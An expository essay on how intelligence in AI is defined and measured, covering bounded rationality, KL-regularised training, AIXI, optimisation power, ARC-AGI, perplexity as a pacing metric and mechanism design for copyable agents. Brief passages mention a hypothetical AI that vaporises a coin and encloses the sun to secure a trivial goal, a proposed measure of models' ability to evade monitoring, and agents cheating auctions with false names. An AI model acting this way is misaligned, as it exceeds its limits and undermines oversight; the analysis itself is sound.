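Suppose the airport traveller, for whom the train has an expected utility of 90 and the taxi 80, takes the taxi nine times in ten out of habit. When β is 0, deliberation would take too much computation, so the habit doesn't change. At β = 0.2, the odds of taking the train rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the traveller takes it 45% of the time. At β = 0.5 the figure is 94%, and it approaches 100% as β grows without limit.

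Ortega and colleagues show how a machine could choose in this way without comparing every option. It draws an option at random from the default q and accepts it with probability e^(β(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. The accepted options have the distribution p*, so this random satisficing is the optimal policy for the given β.

One simulation had a million options, with utilities distributed like the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 10, the machine would need to inspect only about 19 options on average and would get a utility of about 0.89, compared with 0.33 for an option picked at random. Searching a billion options with the same distribution would take no longer.

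The divergence is only a rough measure of effort, though. Whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess is a yes-or-no question, so moving from a fifty–fifty default to the right answer has a divergence of ln 2. Reading the result of a coin toss has the same divergence but takes vastly less computation. Gottwald and Braun defend the measure as a proxy because using more of any resource should go with processing more information. That may be true, but the amount of a resource needed to process the same amount of information can differ enormously between problems.

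### Inattention and drift

Economists arrived at nearly the same formula through Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, which Hoiles and colleagues applied to YouTube comments. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) points out that people now have far more information than they can digest. In the theory, a person decides how much to learn about the options, with a penalty of λ for each unit of information. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that clear, well-organised information may take very little effort to use. If λ is zero, the person can find out which option is best and choose it.

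Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that such a person chooses option i with probability

e^((vᵢ + αᵢ)/λ) / Σ e^((vⱼ + αⱼ)/λ)

where vᵢ is the option's payoff and αᵢ reflects how promising it looked in advance. This is the formula for p*, with β = 1/λ and a default proportional to e^(αᵢ/λ). The default here is not an arbitrary habit, because it comes from the person's own best strategy for gathering information. Gottwald and Braun show the link from the other side: if the agent may also choose its default, the average divergence becomes the measure of information that economists use.

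When all the options look alike in advance, the αs are equal and the result is the ordinary logit formula. This gives the formula another interpretation, in which choices vary because the person has sensibly stopped learning before being sure. The model also solves the problem of the red and blue buses, because a commuter who knows in advance that the two buses are equivalent ignores the duplicate, so the car keeps its half of the trips. Adding an option can also make an existing one *more* popular, which cannot happen in any random utility model.

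Preference training uses the same mathematics, with the original model as the default and the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty for drifting from it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy as the original probability of each answer times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty (the inverse of the β above). If the original model gives an answer 10% of the time, the only other answer scores one point less, and β is 0.5, the trained model should give the first answer 45% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the traveller. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula also covers training on answers that a computer can check, and only the source of the reward differs.

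λ represents the effort of learning, whereas developers choose the drift penalty to keep a model's answers close to its earlier behaviour. The penalty does not necessarily reduce the computation a trained model needs to produce those answers. The formula also describes an ideal result that real training only approximates. In both cases, the formula keeps an option with a default probability of zero at zero, however high its utility or reward.

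### When the designer's reward is not the best one

The designer of a limited agent can also give it a goal different from the designer's own. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors on a three-by-three grid. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared in a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's own reward was 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

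The bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally good and the bird moved at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location, which made it explore systematically until it was close enough to plan a route to the worm.

They searched for the best mix of worm reward and bonus at each planning depth, and compared results by counting only worms. The bonus made no difference at a look-ahead of zero, where the bird acted at random whatever its reward, or at eight steps or more, where it could always plan its way to the worm. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and sometimes a bird with it did at least as well as one that could plan two steps further without it.

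In a second experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but could see the worm only when standing on it, and could not remember which corridors it had already checked:

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best reward with bonus | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracked where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on the bonus as on worms.

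The researchers found these rewards by simulating many agents, so the designer's computation partly replaced the agent's. A badly chosen bonus could also make an agent explore instead of eating. However, in two further environments, where the agent's model of the world was wrong in different ways, a reward tuned for either one worked almost as well in the other.

The experiment also makes it harder to infer goals from choices. An observer could work out this bird's reward perfectly and conclude that it cared mostly about novelty, when its designer wanted only worms. The definition of AI in terms of goals therefore has to specify whose goal it refers to, which in Russell and Subramanian's framework is the designer's.

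### How reasoning models divide their thinking

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the length of the reasoning is a rough measure of how much they compute. Users often control this length. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google let users choose a level of effort. Anthropic let users cap the number of reasoning tokens, and later recommended a setting in which the model adapts its thinking to the task.

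In the experiments in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Extra reasoning made the strongest models' choices less sensitive to nudges, such as a preselected option, but did not remove the effect.

Some of this reasoning has little value. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a small model less likely to write words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often begin another round of checking. Its answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter with hardly any loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) had a model skip its reasoning and produce several answers to each problem in MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems whose proofs a computer can check. The model solved 36% of the problems this way, compared with 35% when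 it reasoned in full and gave a single answer, and it used about a quarter as many tokens. This method works only if a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer.

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking in Good's terms, as a failure to keep reassessing whether further reasoning is worth the computation. Training can teach a model to make a simple version of this judgment. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to choose between no, short and long reasoning with the first token of its answer. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems stayed close to the original model's. It was most accurate on the problems it answered briefly, which suggests that its choices depended on difficulty and weren't random.

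Dividing tokens among several problems is harder, because a token used on one is no longer available for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question had a visible point value, and a single token budget covered the whole exam. A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token and give up on those that are taking too long.

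The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. On 20-question exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. The five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) seriously attempted just 40% of the questions on these exams. In one set of ten-question exams, the models worked on the questions with the most points per token no more often than chance would predict. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with a large budget for that question alone.

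Telling the open-weight models to plan their time raised the share of questions attempted on the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make them favour valuable questions. Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with a crude alternative, in which the model answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. Sharing was better by 2.6 points on average with five questions, about even with ten, and worse by 5 points with twenty, where all seven models scored lower with the shared budget. The comparison slightly favours the equal split, because a model that sees one question at a time cannot be distracted by the others. The models were also not the strongest of 2026. Five had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

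Harder questions did get more tokens, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models react to difficulty while working on a question rather than planning for it. Research on single questions fits this explanation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models used more tokens on items that took people longer, after controlling for the length of the item. A model can therefore put more effort into a hard question without being able to judge which questions deserve it.

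Developers can build that judgment into the surrounding software instead. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents an explicit step for deciding what to compute next. This improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. The agents also used more of their computation budget, so part of the improvement may come from thinking more rather than choosing better. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that ordinary operating systems offer little help with such decisions, because they can limit a program's resources but can't represent its goal or whether pursuing that goal further justifies the resources. Foster lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of deployed agents.

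An agent that receives information gradually must also decide when to start thinking. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, gives the example of a system that reads a sports report before it knows what the question will be. Indexing everything takes 3.25 seconds of computing and always produces the answer on time. Guessing the question in advance takes at most 2.75 seconds, but if the guess is right only 60% of the time, the chance of a correct answer by the deadline is also 60%. Indexing is clearly better when 3.5 seconds of computing are available, but 2.75 seconds isn't enough to index everything, so guessing is better then.

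## Measuring how well a system achieves goals

Russell and Subramanian compare programs by their expected utility in a given set of environments. This measure can rank two chess programs, but it doesn't show whether a chess program is more intelligent than one that plans delivery routes, because the two have different goals and environments. Researchers have proposed several scores that would cover both, but each requires a choice that the definition of intelligence leaves open, such as which environments count most or which resources belong to the agent.

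### A score over all environments

After reviewing many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on one of their own: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The goal is part of the environment, so a chess environment gives a reward for winning and a maze gives one for getting out. The score of an agent π is

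Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, which can't exceed 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because infinitely many cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the environment's shortest description. They do this because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

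Suppose the only environments were two simple games, with descriptions of 2 and 3 bits, and chess, with a description of 10 bits. (Real descriptions are much longer.) A perfect chess program that gets no reward in the simple games scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A crude learner that gets a reward of 0.6 in each simple game and none at chess scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.225. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it, while Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

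Scoring an agent also requires weighing early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up only at step 640. A discount factor would settle which agent is better, but the ranking would then depend on the factor. Legg and Hutter instead limit the total reward in each environment, which builds the trade-off into the environment.

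Legg and Hutter leave the amount of computation out of the score. They argue that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They add that a rat with human problem-solving abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Leaving out computation is reasonable for comparing what finished systems can do, but it gives less help to a designer who has to get the best performance out of a particular machine.

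### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already defined the agent that maximises this score, and called it AIXI. At each step, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far.
2. It weights these programs by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit.
3. It works out the expected total reward of every possible plan under those weights, and takes the first action of the best one.

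AIXI is a version of homo economicus that starts with no knowledge of the world, only a preference for simple explanations. Neither AIXI nor the score can be computed exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and AIXI's planning would be infeasible even if one could. A test can only use a finite sample of environments, so Legg and Veness worked on a practical version of the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

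The best average over all environments also doesn't guarantee good results in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. A specialised driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, while AIXI would have to learn about them by driving.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that runs the programs they measure. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That difference is minor for some purposes, but a translator of only 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

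When the task is only to predict a sequence, a bad choice of machine causes a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence outweighs its effect. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents too, provided the machine was simple, though they admitted they had no elegant solution. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice can matter enormously for agents that act.

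For any policy that a computer can follow, we can choose a reference machine on which an environment that punishes deviating from the policy has a very short description. If the policy is to always press the left of two buttons, for example, everything in this environment is normal as long as the agent presses left, but all rewards stop for good if it ever presses right. While AIXI presses left, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence against the threat. If it gives the threat a probability of 99%, pressing right has an expected reward of at most 0.01, even if doing so would earn the maximum of 1 in a normal environment. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

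In the same way, AIXI could get stuck predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right. An AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

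Leike and Hutter call the contrived machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One researcher tried to rank machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate each other, and found that the procedure never converges on an answer. Another option is to require a short translation into some standard machine, but then the standard machine has to be chosen.

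Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't work either. If an agent counts as optimal when no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, then every policy is optimal, because for each policy some environment rewards what it does and punishes any departure from it. (Shah's utility function for the twitching robot works the same way.) Judging agents by their worst case would give them all a score of zero, since one computable environment never gives any reward.

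AIXI itself is easier to fix. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. But the score still needs weights, and exploration can be dangerous. One design that is sure to learn eventually, on average, has to take actions that it expects to have very bad results.

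In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) raise a different objection, to the simplicity weights. They recognise the measure as a form of expected utility with these weights as probabilities, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They do welcome the measure's focus on decisions in many environments.

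They are especially concerned about missing data. In July 2025, about 67% of households responded to the main US labour survey. If 60% of those households answered yes to some question, the share among all households could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on how the rest would have answered. The simplest assumption is that the households that didn't respond resemble those that did, which gives 60%. Surveying more households at the same response rate wouldn't test that assumption. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence is the ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, and concede that "realistic" is vague too. Their account describes a real skill that the formula assumes, but doesn't provide a score.

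### Optimisation power in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he counts the possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved, and compares them with all the possible outcomes:

optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

The number of bits expresses how unlikely it would be to do as well by chance. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and a one-in-a-trillion target takes about 40. Bits can be compared between agents even though utilities have no fixed zero or unit, because bits depend only on how each agent ranks the outcomes.

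The tenant who found a flat scoring 95 out of 100 achieved 4.3 bits, because one flat in twenty is at least that good. A flat scoring 99.5 counts as 7.6 bits, but finding it took about a hundred viewings instead of ten. Bits don't measure this difference in effort. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires using few resources and succeeding at many kinds of task.

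Almost anything can look like an achievement if an observer chooses the goal after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would get credit for 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming a mind with a goal make the description of events shorter. The coin tosses fail this test because stating the supposed goal takes as long as listing the tosses.

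Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay appeared, gave examples in which the number of bits does not match the intelligence required. One compared producing ten million bits in which all neighbouring bits match with producing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings meet the first condition, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings play as a pleasant song, so success scores fewer bits, although the task is much harder.

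Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial because people think of the short program without noticeable effort. A searcher that tried strings at random and learned only whether each one was right would find the first task harder. The commenter answered that this changes the problem, and that the song would again be much harder if the searcher could also tell better strings from worse ones. Both are right about the searchers they describe. The number of bits depends on the size of the target, but the difficulty also depends on whether the searcher can tell when it is getting closer.

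Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a giant structure around the sun to power its efforts to make sure the coin is really gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, this achieves at most one bit.

### Hanson's production function

To account for efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson rejected this measure on Overcoming Bias and recommended a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features.

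Suppose the tenant views a fixed number of flats, n, and takes the best. The expected quality of that flat is 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 90.9 for ten viewings and 91.7 for eleven. Dividing output by viewings gives about nine points per viewing, but the eleventh viewing adds only 0.8. An economist who knows the whole function can calculate what one more viewing is worth, or what the tenant would gain from being better at spotting promising advertisements. Hanson thought the hard part would be grouping different tasks and inputs, and deciding which features count as intelligence.

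In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing bits by resources was crude. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, they have the same ratio but may not be equally well designed. A random searcher would need about a trillion times as many attempts to gain 40 extra bits, so gaining them by doubling the computation is impressive.

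But he argued that a production function needs a measure of output, which economists usually take from market prices. Someone still has to work out what a drug design or an economic rescue plan is worth, and that takes intelligence. Prices also can't measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because a more capable economy might have different prices.

Using a production function also requires knowing the system's goals. Suppose an observer sees a program treat one unit of memory as worth two units of processor time. Memory may be twice as useful for the program's goal, or the program may be bad at using its processor. Yudkowsky wanted a measure he could apply to an unfamiliar mind without assuming which explanation was true.

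In the comments, Hanson had already replied to the point about prices, writing that markets do help to group and measure inputs and that any measure would have even more trouble without them. Hanson's approach works well for a fixed task with known inputs, and AI developers routinely plot a model's accuracy against the computation it uses. No such curve exists for comparing systems with different goals and inputs. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

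### Intelligence or power

Hanson had also pointed out that wealth and power allow people to achieve unlikely goals, and asked how intelligence differs from them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He argued that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence as skill with abstract ideas avoids this result, but then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

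Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore doubts that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding will make any single system powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete other firms in ordinary commercial ways.

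One reader replied that humans must combine different people's abilities to achieve large goals. An AI could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. This is a serious argument that AI could become powerful, but it partly supports Patel's account, because the copies would get their power by working together.

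Neither argument shows that the definition is wrong. McCarthy defined intelligence as only the *computational* part of the ability to achieve goals, which leaves out Stalin's secret police. Legg and Hutter evaluate every agent in the same environments from the same starting position, and Stalin's career is evidence about only one environment. Similarly, people taking an intelligence test all get the same amount of time and no calculator.

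Deciding what to hold fixed is harder for a machine. Computer Go contests let entrants bring their own hardware, so a faster processor counts as part of the player. Knowledge raises the same problem. In an example from Overcoming Bias, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein purely by knowing what to type, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

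### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet deals with the password problem by defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His measure, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice rounds and the other after ten million. A test of skill would rate them equal. Chollet would rate the first one higher, unless its designers had built in knowledge of the game.

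Legg and Hutter similarly worried that a computer could pass human intelligence tests with a collection of algorithms for standard question types and be nearly useless at anything else. They were interested in dynamic tests, in which the subject has to learn during the test. Their formula also rewards quick learners, who lose less reward while learning. But it gives full credit for built-in knowledge, whereas Chollet discounts it. This difference affects whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, since the adult can do more but the child may learn faster.

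Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and the rules vary so much that memorised answers should be little help. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the test's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its cost, and the organisers now publish both. They have also made harder versions, the third of which, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

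### Text prediction as a yardstick

Developers of language models have long tracked a much simpler number, the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values are better for both.

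*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this number to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on its own internal code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Those losses correspond to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37% and 47%, a modest-looking improvement that accompanied a large change in what the models could do.

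Legg and Hutter discuss a 1999 proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. Better prediction allows better compression because more probable tokens need fewer bits. A token with a probability of 1/8, for example, needs only 3 bits. The best programs of the time compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people's guesses implied about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Pachocki argues that most other AI methods work by harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor.

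Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed with an essay on limits on 30 November. The same day, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity was a good candidate for such a measure.

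Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

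| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores much higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and scores lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. This is strong evidence that loss doesn't determine capability once reinforcement learning plays a large part. It makes sense in terms of the definition, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction, while reinforcement learning rewards results. (Whether a model that only predicts text has goals at all is a separate question.)

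Kaplan also objects that companies could alter their measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss alone would, in Kaplan's view, also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Because each company uses its own code for the test, only the rates of improvement can be compared directly between companies, not the losses themselves.

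The capability index also has weaknesses. As *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, explains, it combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score using item response theory. In its simplest form, this theory takes the formula for choosing between two answers and replaces the two utilities with a model's ability and a question's difficulty, so the index's zero and unit are as arbitrary as those of a utility scale. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether they are a fair selection. A different set could rank the same models differently, which is a practical version of the reference-machine problem.

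Kaplan proposes several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief says the post also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. Measuring evasion or research speed avoids much of the difficulty of defining general intelligence. For example, a company can test how often a model gets past a monitor without deciding how much skill at chess should count toward its intelligence.

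## Agents that can be copied, reset and read

The measures of intelligence above rate one agent at a time, but when an agent trades, bargains or shares a budget, its results also depend on what other agents do. Game theory, the branch of economics that studies such situations, usually assumes that each player has one lasting identity and private thoughts. A software agent may have neither, because its owner can run a thousand copies of it, erase its memory, register it under a new name, or let outsiders read its code. This makes some agreements possible that people would struggle to reach, and it makes some kinds of cheating much easier.

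### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result. *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (Varian, 1995) uses the example of an auction meant to give an item to whoever values it most. The auction can fail if bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays its own bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 2 but wrongly believes that the only rival values it at ½. That bidder will bid just over ½, and the rival, who actually values the item at 1, can then win.

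In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values an item at $50. If the best rival bid is $40, every bid above $40 wins at the same price, so bidding less than $50 saves nothing and risks losing. If the best rival bid is $60, the agent can win only by paying $10 more than the item is worth to it. Bidding $50 is therefore best whatever the others bid, so the agent doesn't need to guess their bids.

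Critics had long complained that game theory takes a "hyper-rational" view of people. Twenty years before Parkes and Wellman, Varian suggested that this view might suit software agents, which presumably compute much better than people.

Varian also saw a new problem with shopping agents, which have to know the most their owners would pay. A seller who could read that figure would charge exactly that much. A clever opponent may be able to find an agent's limit without reading it. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its owner's minimum, a buyer can start at zero and raise the offer slightly until the agent accepts. The Vickrey auction reduces the need for secrecy, because the winner's price depends on the other bids. But a record of honest bids would still help a seller set prices later, and a dishonest auctioneer who could read a bid in advance could add a fake one just below it.

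### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Parkes and Wellman use these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives A 6 instead of 4 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had cooperated.

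The game can also include a mediator, a program that either player can authorise to move on its behalf. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but if only one does, it defects for that player.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| A defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Delegating is better for A than cooperating in every column. It is as good as defecting in the first two columns and better in the third, where A gets 4 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so neither player risks anything by delegating, and both delegate and get 4. Mutual defection remains stable in the weak sense that a player facing a defector gets 1 whether they defect or delegate, but neither player has a reason to choose defection over delegation.

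The mediator neither pays nor punishes the players. It works only if both players trust it to follow its rule, and if a player who delegates can't secretly make a different move. Both conditions are easier to check when the mediator is a short program than when it is a person making a promise.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, want mediators to influence the earlier decision of what kind of agent to deploy. In one of their examples, two firms choose models to bargain over a contract, and the second firm can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Both firms do best with a cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, they still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm is slightly worse off,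 so it would not have agreed to the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can hurt those who did well without it, and that badly chosen restrictions can stifle innovation.

Sometimes a promise of payment is enough to change what agents do. Suppose two firms' agents must use the same message format. If both use ordinary language, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each firm loses 2. A platform could promise the first firm a bonus of 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second firm doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first firm's best choice whatever the second firm does. The second firm, knowing this, uses it too, so the platform never has to pay.

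### False names and fresh starts

Varian describes a more general Vickrey auction for several items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get. Each bidder again does best by reporting its true values, as long as each takes part only once.

Suppose a data centre auctions two hours of computing time. One customer has a job that needs both hours and is worth $100. Another values each hour separately at $40. If both bid honestly, the first customer gets both hours and pays $80, the amount the two hours were worth to the second.

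But the second customer could open two accounts and have each bid $90 for one hour. Their combined bid of $180 exceeds $100, so they win. Without the first account, the other bidders could have got $100 of value. With it they get $90, so that account pays the $10 difference. The second account pays $10 for the same reason. The second customer therefore pays $20 for computing time worth $80, the customer who needed it most gets nothing, and the seller's income falls by $60. People can open false accounts too, but software can open and run them in bulk.

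Bidders may not need false names if they can abandon a bid without penalty. In 1993 a company called Ucom won an Australian satellite-television licence with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. The next-highest bid was also Ucom's. Varian reports that after several more defaults, Ucom got the licence for A$117 million.

Reputation also deters cheating less when agents can take new names. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma above with different partners, who cooperate with anyone who has no record of cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always cooperates gets 4 a round, worth 40 in total. One that cheats under a permanent name gets 6 once and then 1 in every later round, worth 15. But an agent that cheats and takes a new name after each round gets 6 every time, worth 60.

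If everyone did this, partners would stop trusting newcomers, including honest ones. A fee for each new name would help, though honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Cheating gains 2 now, and the fee is due next round, when it counts for 90% as much, so any fee above about 2.2 makes cheating unprofitable. Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus*, a commentator's essay, describes an agent's identity as the product of its prompts, memory, logs and permissions, and concludes that markets for agents need reputation systems. A record attached to the agent's legal owner would be harder to shed than one attached to any of these four components.

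### Playing against a copy

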